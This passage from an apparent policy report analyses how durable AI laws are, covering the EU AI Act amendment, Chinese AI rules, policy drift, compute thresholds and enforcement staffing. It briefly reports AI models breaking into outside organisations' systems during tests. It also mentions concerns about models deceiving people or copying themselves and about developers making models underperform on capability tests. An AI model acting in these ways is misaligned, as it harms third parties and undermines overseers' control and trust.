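The amendment gave the AI Office more power than it took away. The office already supervised models, and chatbots and other systems that a developer builds on its own model. The amendment extends this to systems built by another company in the same corporate group, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including policing, border control and banking. The office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

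### Why so many veto players agreed so quickly

The August 2026 start date explains most of the speed of the talks. Without a new law, the high-risk duties would have begun automatically, so opponents of the duties needed everyone's consent to avoid them. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the pace of the talks to pressure to finish before that date. The negotiators settled only nine days after the April session failed.

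A deadline makes people hurry only if they dislike what happens when it passes. The missing standards gave even supporters of the Act a reason to want a delay. A member of Parliament who thought the high-risk rules were right could still see that many companies wouldn't know how to follow them and that some countries had nobody to enforce them. The regulation gives these same reasons for the delay.

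The standards bodies had no vote on the Act, but their lateness had much the same effect as a vote to postpone it. Industry experts do a lot of the work on the bodies' committees, though there is no sign that they stalled on purpose. A legislature that makes compliance depend on documents from an outside body risks delay with every deadline. Illinois runs the same risk, because nobody has yet set standards for its auditors.

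Political preferences had also changed. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies, and the election that June shifted Parliament to the right. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes the positions in the later talks. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was hindering industrial AI. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, wanted less bureaucracy, while the other, Michael McNamara, pressed for civil liberties safeguards and the nudifier ban. Large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, and some civil society groups saw the whole bill as a retreat.

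The shift in preferences best explains why the Commission made the proposal and why machinery makers got special treatment, but the shift was probably modest. If most of the veto players had turned against the high-risk rules, they could have repealed them or cut them back severely while the law was being amended. Instead they kept most of the requirements and changed when they apply.

The nudifier ban may have helped the deal through Parliament. It came after users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people in late 2025. McNamara's side called it a key part of Parliament's mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Members who disliked the delay could vote for the package because of the ban. The simplest version of the spatial model leaves out this kind of trade.

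Support in Parliament fell by 146 votes between the March mandate and the final deal, while opposition rose by only 12. Many of the 174 members who abstained presumably didn't want to endorse the package or have the duties start in August.

### Whether the Act was durable

The Act's text has mostly survived. Legislators repealed none of its main groups of duties, and no court has struck any down. The main exception is the machinery rules, though the Commission must write requirements into machinery law that give a consistent level of protection. Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* notes that these changes were the first amendment to the Act since its adoption in June 2024.

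The survival of the duties on models is weak evidence that vetoes protect a law. The Commission never proposed to repeal or delay them in the omnibus, so nobody had to block an attempt. The Commission's control over proposals may have kept such changes from being proposed, but it also had no obvious reason to seek them, because it enforces these rules itself and the largest developers had mostly signed the code.

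The vetoes protected some smaller rules. The Commission had proposed to free companies from registering certain systems that they had classified as not high-risk, but the final text only simplifies the registration. The Commission had also wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff with encouragement from governments, but the negotiators kept a weaker duty. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they also shortened the extra time existing systems get to comply with the rule on marking AI-generated content by two months, to December 2026. Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement* describes the original simplifications as modest and says the trilogue watered them down.

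Some parts of the Act took effect on time, but others were postponed. The first bans began as planned in February 2025, followed by the duties for general-purpose AI models in August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce those duties in August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems will start 16 months late, and those for high-risk AI in products will start a year late. These high-risk duties affect more companies than any other part of the Act, so someone who cares mainly about AI in hiring or credit scoring could reasonably say that the Act has failed so far.

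The delay also makes the law permanently weaker for some systems. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its developer later changes the design significantly. The amendment moved that cut-off along with the start date. Suppose a company first sells a program for ranking job applicants in March 2027. It would have had to comply from the first sale under the old dates, but now it can keep selling the program after December 2027 without ever complying, as long as it doesn't redesign it significantly. The delay affects public authorities less, because systems intended for their use must comply by August 2030.

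Other changes loosen some rules and tighten others. A component that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger someone. More medium-sized companies get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. But the new ban makes the Act stricter than it was in 2024. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. This is useful evidence that the cuts were shallow, because it comes from a critic who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and regrets that the omnibus didn't fix this.

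The AI Act could still become less strict without another full vote. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product-safety laws already give equal protection, so that companies can skip the Act's matching duties. It will do so through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Parliament needs 361 votes to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. People who want to keep the existing duties therefore have to assemble a majority, a burden that usually falls on those who want to change the law. Under the regulation, however, these exemptions must not lower the overall level of protection, and a court could enforce that.

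The two new start dates could also be postponed. If most of the standards are still missing in mid-2027, the argument for the first delay will apply again, and there will be a precedent for postponing. Fixed dates help the Act's supporters only if complying by then is practical.

### Enforcement against frontier developers

The AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation under any of the three American state laws. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

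The office is small for the job. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. The amended Act requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

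OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Models from both companies had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient. No developer appears to have paid a fine under the model rules by early December. Four months is too short to expect one, but by asking follow-up questions the office has already done more than the states visibly have.

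The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the Act. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this puts the break-ins beyond the AI Office's reach. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should update the law to cover models in testing. An update would require a new proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament, and the support of at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy would need only one other government to block it. Supporters would also have to reopen the chapter on models, which the first amendment barely changed, and that would give the chapter's opponents a chance to weaken it.

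## How China makes AI rules and how long they last

China took about four months to regulate generative AI, from the first public draft to a rule in force. The EU's AI Act took more than three years. Because China has few formal vetoes, its rules should be quick to make and quick to undo. Agencies have been quick to make the rules they can issue by themselves, but none appears to have repealed any of the main AI rules so far. Despite the few vetoes, the comprehensive AI law that the government put on its agenda in 2023 still doesn't exist.

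### Statutes, regulations and measures

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets in full only once a year, so its Standing Committee passes most statutes. The committee usually considers a bill two or three times over several months. Regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below statutes. Rules issued by ministries and agencies, often called "measures" or "provisions", rank below those regulations. China's main AI-specific rules are all ministry or agency rules.

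Under China's Legislation Law, a ministry can't add to people's duties unless a statute or a State Council decision gives it a basis, and it can set only small fines on its own authority. The agencies that signed a rule can repeal it without going through the legislature, and the State Council can annul it without their consent.

The Communist Party leadership stands above all three levels. The Standing Committee's five-year legislative plans need the approval of the Party's central leadership (NPC Observer, 2023). Under the Committee's 2026 plan, officials must also report to the central leadership major questions that arise during drafting (全国人大常委会, 2026). The leadership can therefore stop a bill long before anyone votes on it.

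China also routinely undoes rules. Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026) reports that, according to a justice ministry briefing, the government's recent clean-ups amended 58 laws and regulations and repealed 28 in seven batches. Some had become outdated when ministries were reorganised.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

On 11 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, published draft rules for generative AI. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) call the draft extraordinarily strict. Developers would have had to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their data, which is effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles that proposed specific changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied more quietly.

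Seven agencies issued the final version on 10 July, according to *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Mok, 2023). They were the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security. The measures took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft came out.

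| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public | Leaves out organisations that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Take effective steps to improve them |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities |
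| Users | Verify their real identity | No such duty |
| Security assessment | Before offering any service to the public | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | None of its own; refers to penalties in existing statutes |

Dropping the identity check changed less than it seems, because the CAC's earlier rules on synthetic media already required one. The change in scope mattered much more because it exempted research labs and companies that use their models only internally.

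The draft came from one agency and the final text from seven, so the six extra veto players may have narrowed it, much as Hochul narrowed the RAISE Act. But Singer and Sheehan's account also fits a simpler explanation, that the leadership changed its mind. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. The NDRC signed second, ahead of five other agencies, and Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a sign of bureaucratic influence. The NDRC, which is concerned with growth, had gained influence relative to an agency concerned with control, but perhaps only because the leadership let it. It is hard to tell from outside whether the text changed because the agencies bargained or because the leadership wanted something different.

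Either way, the CAC made these concessions before the measures took effect, so they say nothing about durability.

### The rules before and after

| Rule | Start | Main duties | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms; let users switch off personalised recommendations | No known change to the text |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Label synthetic content; check users' identity | No known change; the labelling rules add detail |
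| Generative AI | August 2023 | Keep output lawful; assess and register certain services | No known change |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata | No known change |
| Human-like AI services, such as AI companions | Draft in December 2025, final version by October 2026 | Rules for AI that imitates a person and engages users emotionally | New |

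The agencies have added rules instead of replacing them. The 2023 generative AI measures reuse the algorithm registry from 2022, and the labelling rules refer to the earlier rules on synthetic media. Chambers, a legal guide, dates the draft rules on human-like services to 27 December 2025. By October 2026, the state-run weekly Liaowang listed the final version among the rules that local lawmakers had to work within, and still treated the generative AI measures as current.

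The 2023 measures are officially titled "interim", but they have no expiry date. They have now lasted more than two and a half times as long as the executive order Biden signed that autumn and Trump revoked.

That comparison makes the Chinese rules look too durable, because China has had the same leader throughout, and a single decision-maker has no reason to repeal rules they still like. But the leadership's priorities did change. According to Singer and Sheehan, the agencies wrote the first two rules during a crackdown on technology companies, when leaders felt confident about the economy and about Chinese AI. Both rules then stayed in force for more than two years while the same leaders were trying to help those companies catch up. Still, the leaders may have wanted to keep control of online content the whole time, and they could ease the pressure on companies without amending the rules.

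### The law that dropped out of the plans

The State Council (2023), China's cabinet, released its legislative plan for the year on 6 June. The plan's official project list (国务院, 2023) names 17 bills that the State Council intended to send to the Standing Committee, along with the ministries responsible for drafting each one. A draft AI law is among 34 other bills still in preparation, for which the list names no drafters.

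A year later the law was in the same position, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. In May 2025 the cabinet's new plan no longer named it. That plan and the Standing Committee's plan for the same year promised only legislation for the healthy development of AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025).

The Standing Committee's 2026 plan lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review, and none of them is about AI. AI appears only among the topics on which officials should do research and drafting, with a review to follow as circumstances allow. In the preface to its own 2026 plan, the State Council promises faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. But the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows no AI law among the 14 bills due for submission or the 28 in preparation.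 Long waits are common for bills in preparation. Nine others that were in that group in 2023, including a telecommunications law, were still there in 2026. The AI law was also in that group in 2023 but is no longer listed.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued in 2025 that the new wording didn't make an AI law less urgent. She thought it left room for a general law alongside separate laws on data, algorithms and particular uses. She also pointed out that other laws had disappeared from annual plans and passed later. That is a good reason not to read too much into one plan, though the AI law was still missing from the 2026 plans.

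Wang Hongyu, an official on the Standing Committee's legislative staff, had given a plainer reason in July 2024: too much concern for safety could hold back the technology and make China lose its competitive position. He preferred to interpret existing laws flexibly and fill gaps with small, quick statutes or amendments. As a warning, he cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each motor vehicle.

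The Standing Committee has since done roughly what Wang described. In October 2025 it amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It puts no specific duty on developers, so it is milder than the measures the agencies had issued without a legislative vote. The amendment also raised fines for breaches of the law's other duties.

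Officials kept promising further AI legislation during 2026. In March the justice minister said research on AI legislation would speed up, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) covers an NDRC briefing on 31 July. Its headline is about faster work on an AI law, but the spokesman's reported remarks were about risk monitoring and emergency response. The clearest statement came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said the government would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) also reports that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

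Three days later, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization but passed no AI law. It did pass a law against cross-border corruption, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. The 2026 plan had listed that law for a first review, so it went from first review to adoption within a year. So the formal procedure is very unlikely to be what is delaying the AI law.

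By the end of that session, 41 months had passed since the State Council first listed an AI law. The EU took about 40 months to get from the Commission's proposal to an Act in force, with Parliament and 27 governments involved. The comparison is a little unfair to China, because the EU count starts with a finished draft. Still, such a long delay in a system with so few formal vetoes is evidence against the idea that formal vetoes are the main reason AI laws are hard to pass.

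### Vetoes that no law provides for

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described another source of delay in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They studied energy projects, including the Three Gorges dam, which ministries and provinces with opposing interests had argued over for decades. In China, a ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give orders to the other. Unless someone above them steps in, they have to bargain, and either can stall by refusing to cooperate. Lieberthal later called this system "fragmented authoritarianism".

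Andrew Mertha updated the idea in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009). He studied disputes over dams in which journalists, environmental groups and dissatisfied officials joined the bargaining and in some cases stopped construction. The scholars who helped soften the generative AI draft had a similar role. They had no vote but could give one agency arguments to use against another.

The theory may explain why China has no comprehensive AI law. Such a law would probably have to settle which agency is in charge of AI, and several agencies already issue their own rules. An agency that expects to lose authority under the law has good reason not to hurry. But this is a guess based on incentives, because no public record shows an agency blocking the law. The leadership may instead not have wanted the law yet, as Wang Hongyu's speech suggests.

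The leadership can overrule an informal veto, but not a formal one. Suppose a rule stands at 4 on the 0-to-10 scale of strictness, and two agencies can't agree on changing it. The leadership can overrule them, but doing so takes time and attention that it values at two points of strictness. If its ideal point is 5, stepping in would gain it only one point, so it leaves the rule at 4. It would do the same with any ideal point between 2 and 6. If a serious accident then moves its ideal point to 9, stepping in gains it five points, so it raises the rule to 9. A formal veto player content with 4 would have blocked that change.

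Informal vetoes therefore protect a rule from small changes but not large ones. Its text could stay the same for years and then change completely within weeks.

Many provinces and cities are moving ahead of national policy on AI, although they can also stall it. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed laws to promote their AI industries in 2022. Liaowang reports that by October 2026, Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had each given an AI law a first review, and Guangzhou was about to start its third. Guangdong and Hangzhou had published drafts for comment. Most of these drafts promote the industry, but they also repeat national duties such as security assessments and content labels. Some go further, for instance requiring developers to explain how their algorithms work.

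These local laws may help bring about a national law, much as California's law gave New York a text to copy. But they have less protection than American state laws. Local laws in China can't conflict with national ones, so the Standing Committee could displace them all with a single statute, without needing votes from an opposition party.

### When enforcement changes and the text doesn't

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains why Chinese regulation of technology companies swings between lax and harsh. While the leadership wants growth, agencies hold back and problems build up. When the leadership signals that it wants tougher regulation, every agency wants to show that it is responding, so together they regulate too harshly. The leadership tells them to ease off once the economic damage is obvious.

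These swings don't require new law. China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008 and was still unamended when regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices in April 2021. Someone who tracked only the law's text would have seen 13 years of stability and missed the crackdown.

Singer and Sheehan describe a similar cycle in AI policy, which they link to the economy and the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. From 2017 to early 2020 the government invested heavily and regulated little. It then tightened control until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and loosened it while Chinese companies caught up. The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 restored the leadership's confidence, but the economy was still weak. The two influences were pushing policy in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, so Singer and Sheehan didn't predict what would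 follow.

Vague wording makes such changes easy. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. Officials can ignore such a duty for years, then use it to put pressure on a company.

Technical documents can also change how strict a rule is. After the 2023 measures came out, TC260, a standards committee linked to the CAC, wrote detailed requirements for generative AI services. Under the 2024 version, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The committee could raise or lower those figures without amending the measures.

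Singer and Sheehan see signs of easing in the CAC's approvals, which rose from 64 generative AI services in 2023 to 238 in 2024. The measures applied for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose by only about 40%, from about 14 to about 20. Some of that increase may reflect more applicants.

According to Geopolitechs, a regulator first publicly announced penalties under the 2023 measures in June 2025, almost two years after the measures took effect. Shanghai's internet regulator had ordered several services offline until they complied. Three companies resumed service without approval or adequate safeguards, and the regulator placed them under formal investigation. The violations it found included cloning a user's voice without consent and letting users generate pornographic or violent images.

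In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argues that the rules look stricter than they are, because the state has invested so much in AI companies that it prefers to treat them leniently. The long wait for public penalties fits her view. But Singer and Sheehan report that CAC teams audited how reliably models handled politically sensitive questions, so the leniency doesn't seem to have extended to political content.

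China's AI rules have been durable on two of the four measures: the texts have survived and the duties have started on schedule. Their strictness and enforcement depend on what the leadership currently wants. Chinese leaders may rarely repeal AI rules partly because they can change strictness and enforcement without doing so.

### How much of this concerns frontier safety

Most of these rules deal with what AI systems say to the public. In a study of the 2023 measures, Zou and Zhang call the safety and security of information content a particular concern. The rules have no equivalent of the published safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require, and they set no computing-power threshold above which extra duties apply. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Singer contrasts China's rules with California's law, which requires companies to plan for an AI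 system escaping human control or causing many deaths.

Content rules can still help with catastrophic risk in a limited way. A developer has to test its model's answers before release and can lose the right to offer the model. Officials could extend this process to questions about biological weapons. In its 2024 document, TC260 already asks developers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the document sets no test for any of these.

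Other Chinese work on frontier risks has been mostly voluntary. Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, 16 Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those companies from around the world had made in Seoul in May 2024. A few weeks later, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. Xi Jinping has also warned the Party's Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Companies can abandon voluntary commitments without any change in law, and Xi's warning creates no legal duty, although companies and officials may treat it as a signal of future policy.

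The 2023 measures don't apply to a model until its developer offers it to the public. This exemption, which the agencies added in July 2023, also matters more for frontier safety than for content. A model that a company uses only internally can't spread forbidden ideas to the public, but it could still help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. The safety standards that the NDRC promised in November would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, so they could close this gap if they bind developers before release.

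## How a law can weaken without being repealed

Chinese officials can loosen a rule by choosing to enforce it less. In a system with many veto players, a rule can also loosen without anyone choosing it when the world changes and the players can't agree to update the text, which political scientists call drift.

In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) used the idea to explain why American social programmes protected people less and less although Congress had cut few of them. For example, a 1974 law on workplace benefits barred states from regulating health plans that employers financed themselves. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time, when insurers ran most plans. Employers then rushed to set up exempt plans, and the clause increasingly hindered states that wanted to extend health cover. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from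 revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

A law drifts when conditions change after it is written, so that the same text achieves less. Restoring the original effect takes a new law, and a veto player who prefers the weakened law can block the new one. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, conclude that drift is most likely when parties are polarised, there are many veto points and the law has weak provisions for automatic updating. Blocking an update also attracts less attention than repealing a popular law. Often nobody has to block an update, because legislators are busy with other things.

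Vetoes can preserve a law's text while defeating its purpose. In the invented state from earlier, the governor prefers a strictness of 2, the Assembly 5 and the Senate 8. Suppose the law starts at 4 and technical change reduces its effect to 2. Both chambers want to restore it to 4, but the governor vetoes the update because the law now has the effect the governor prefers, which the chambers would never have voted for. If the effect fell further, to 1, the governor would accept an update to as much as 3, and at 0 would accept 4 again. The loss is therefore hardest to reverse when drift stops at the level the most lenient veto player prefers.

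Drift can also expand a policy, as Galvin and Hacker found with federal disability insurance. If the law at 4 came to burden companies as much as a law at 6 would, the Senate would block any attempt to relax it.

### What a fixed compute threshold covers

Frontier AI laws can become both too broad and too narrow over time, because they use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which models they cover. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California, New York and Illinois.

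Each year, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU threshold. The first model it estimated to be above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030.

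Meanwhile, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its higher estimate of 60 times by tracking the models that reached each level with the least compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling prices of open models to estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, though this reflects the cost of running models more than the cost of training them.

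The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed to match it in two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The bottom row probably shouldn't be taken literally. Epoch AI warns that all such estimates are based on limited data, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of its author's earlier papers implied. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a threshold would look outdated within a few years.

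Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, enough to fall under the American laws. At the tenfold rate, a startup could match it in 2027 with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a fiftieth of the American threshold and a fifth of the European one. The largest training runs would meanwhile have grown to about 5 × 10²⁷. The laws would still cover the most capable models, along with many that no longer stand out, but would miss new models as capable as the one they covered in 2025. This gap matters little if the laws aim only to monitor the most capable models, but a lot if the 2025 model was already good enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

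Developers have also moved some of their computing from training models to running them. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that OpenAI's small model o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet would almost certainly have escaped California's vetoed SB 1047. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), estimates that the new methods let developers cut the computing used in the main stage of training roughly tenfold for the same performance. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship when California passed SB 53, used less and so may have been below the state's threshold. Epoch AI expected this dip in training compute to be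 temporary.

Using more computing to run a model can only partly make up for less training. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens (fragments of text) to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, although Ruiloba Portilla's summary puts the usual figure at about 25 times more computing in use for a tenfold reduction in training. A company with millions of customers would probably not want to use that much more computing on every question, but someone planning a single cyberattack might. Still, the gains level off, and models with more training scored higher when given the same amount of computing in use, so Ruiloba Portilla thinks training thresholds remain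 workable.

Changing the number may not be enough to keep a compute threshold current. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An early example kept 97% of the large model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, and regulators usually count only the compute used to train the small model. The EU counts compute used to generate artificial training data, while Biden's executive order did not. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether failed training runs should count too, and worry that states with the same threshold will answer differently. Whoever writes the counting rules can therefore change what a law covers without changing its threshold.

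### Who can update a rule

The obvious way to prevent drift is to let someone update the rule without a full legislative vote, but that person can then also weaken it. Hacker calls it conversion when the people who run a policy use it for different ends without changing its text. When the text is hard to amend, he expects drift if it gives those people little discretion and conversion if it gives them a lot.

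| Remedy | Who controls updates | Effect on durability | New veto or discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that an agency can change | The agency | Text lasts; strictness can move either way | Agency can loosen the rule or do nothing |
| Rule aimed at large companies | Legislature | Coverage ages more slowly | Little, but small developers escape |
| Mandatory review | Legislature, after advice | Text stays hard to change | Advisers help set the agenda but can't decide |
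| Expiry date | All the veto players | Law ends unless they renew it | Any one of them can end it |
| Outside standards | Standards bodies | Duties can tighten without a vote | Late or lenient standards weaken the law |

A body with the power to update a rule may not use it. The EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models is adjustable. *Article 51* (European Commission) requires the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can do so by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can only block. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the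 year. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no such risk. This discretion lets the Commission make corrections in individual cases where the threshold is a poor proxy for risk, but it also gives large developers something to lobby for after the law has passed.

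An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should prefer simple definitions that outsiders can check and that let developers determine before training whether the law will apply. Legislators can ignore the advice, and any change needs both chambers and usually the governor, so the amendment made SB 53's coverage harder to weaken by regulation but more exposed to drift as AI changes.

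SB 53 gives the most discretion to developers. A large developer must follow its own safety framework, but it can change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore weaken its commitments and still comply with the law. This would be conversion by the regulated party, and the main check on it would be bad publicity.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, using a trigger such as a developer's yearly spending on AI research. American law often takes this approach in finance and insurance, where products also change quickly. A company trigger can cover small models, reasoning techniques and the theft of research secrets without defining training compute. The state laws adopt this approach only in part, since their heaviest duties apply only to companies with both $500 million in revenue and a model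 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In California the framework has to cover only models above the compute threshold, so a small but capable model from the same company can fall outside it.

Money thresholds also lose force over time, but more slowly than compute thresholds. With 3% inflation, a fixed $500 million loses about 14% of its value in five years. Over the same period, even the slowest rate in the earlier table cuts the compute needed for a given ability by 97%. The bigger weakness of a company trigger is that it misses a startup that matches last year's frontier models on a small budget.

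An expiry date can reverse drift that no ordinary vote could. In the invented state, where the law's effect had slipped to 2, expiry would return the default outcome to 0, and the governor would again accept a 4. But a governor at 0 would let the law lapse. Expiry dates suit policies with powerful beneficiaries, which frontier AI laws mostly lack. Crooked Timber's *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift* (2010) quotes an account of American tax cuts whose supporters expected the wealthy beneficiaries to fight for their extension.

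Relying on outside standards avoids a vote, but it can delay a law, as the EU's late standards have shown. SB 53 uses outside standards more loosely, requiring developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. This requirement can't delay the law, but it also doesn't oblige anyone to meet a particular standard.

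Another option is a rule that takes effect once models reach some measured ability. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that this works better in theory than in practice. A precise test encourages developers to train models for it or deliberately make them underperform on it, while a vague one leaves the decision to an expert panel. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect at first.

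### Staff, budgets and fines

The vetoes that protect a law's text don't protect its budget, which usually needs new approval every year. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it independent technical advice, and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding, as Asterisk recounts. Opponents of an AI law could likewise cut off funding for its enforcers. They could also leave that funding unchanged while the enforcers' workload grows, which Galvin and Hacker count as drift.

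The EU's AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit when its powers to fine model developers began in August 2026, or about one for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had found above the EU threshold a year earlier. If the projection of more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by 2030 is right, the same team would have at least five models per person, and more at the EU's lower threshold. Some of those models will never reach Europe, and one investigation can cover several related models, but the workload per person would still grow. Colorado budgeted for less than half of one full-time position to enforce its replacement act.

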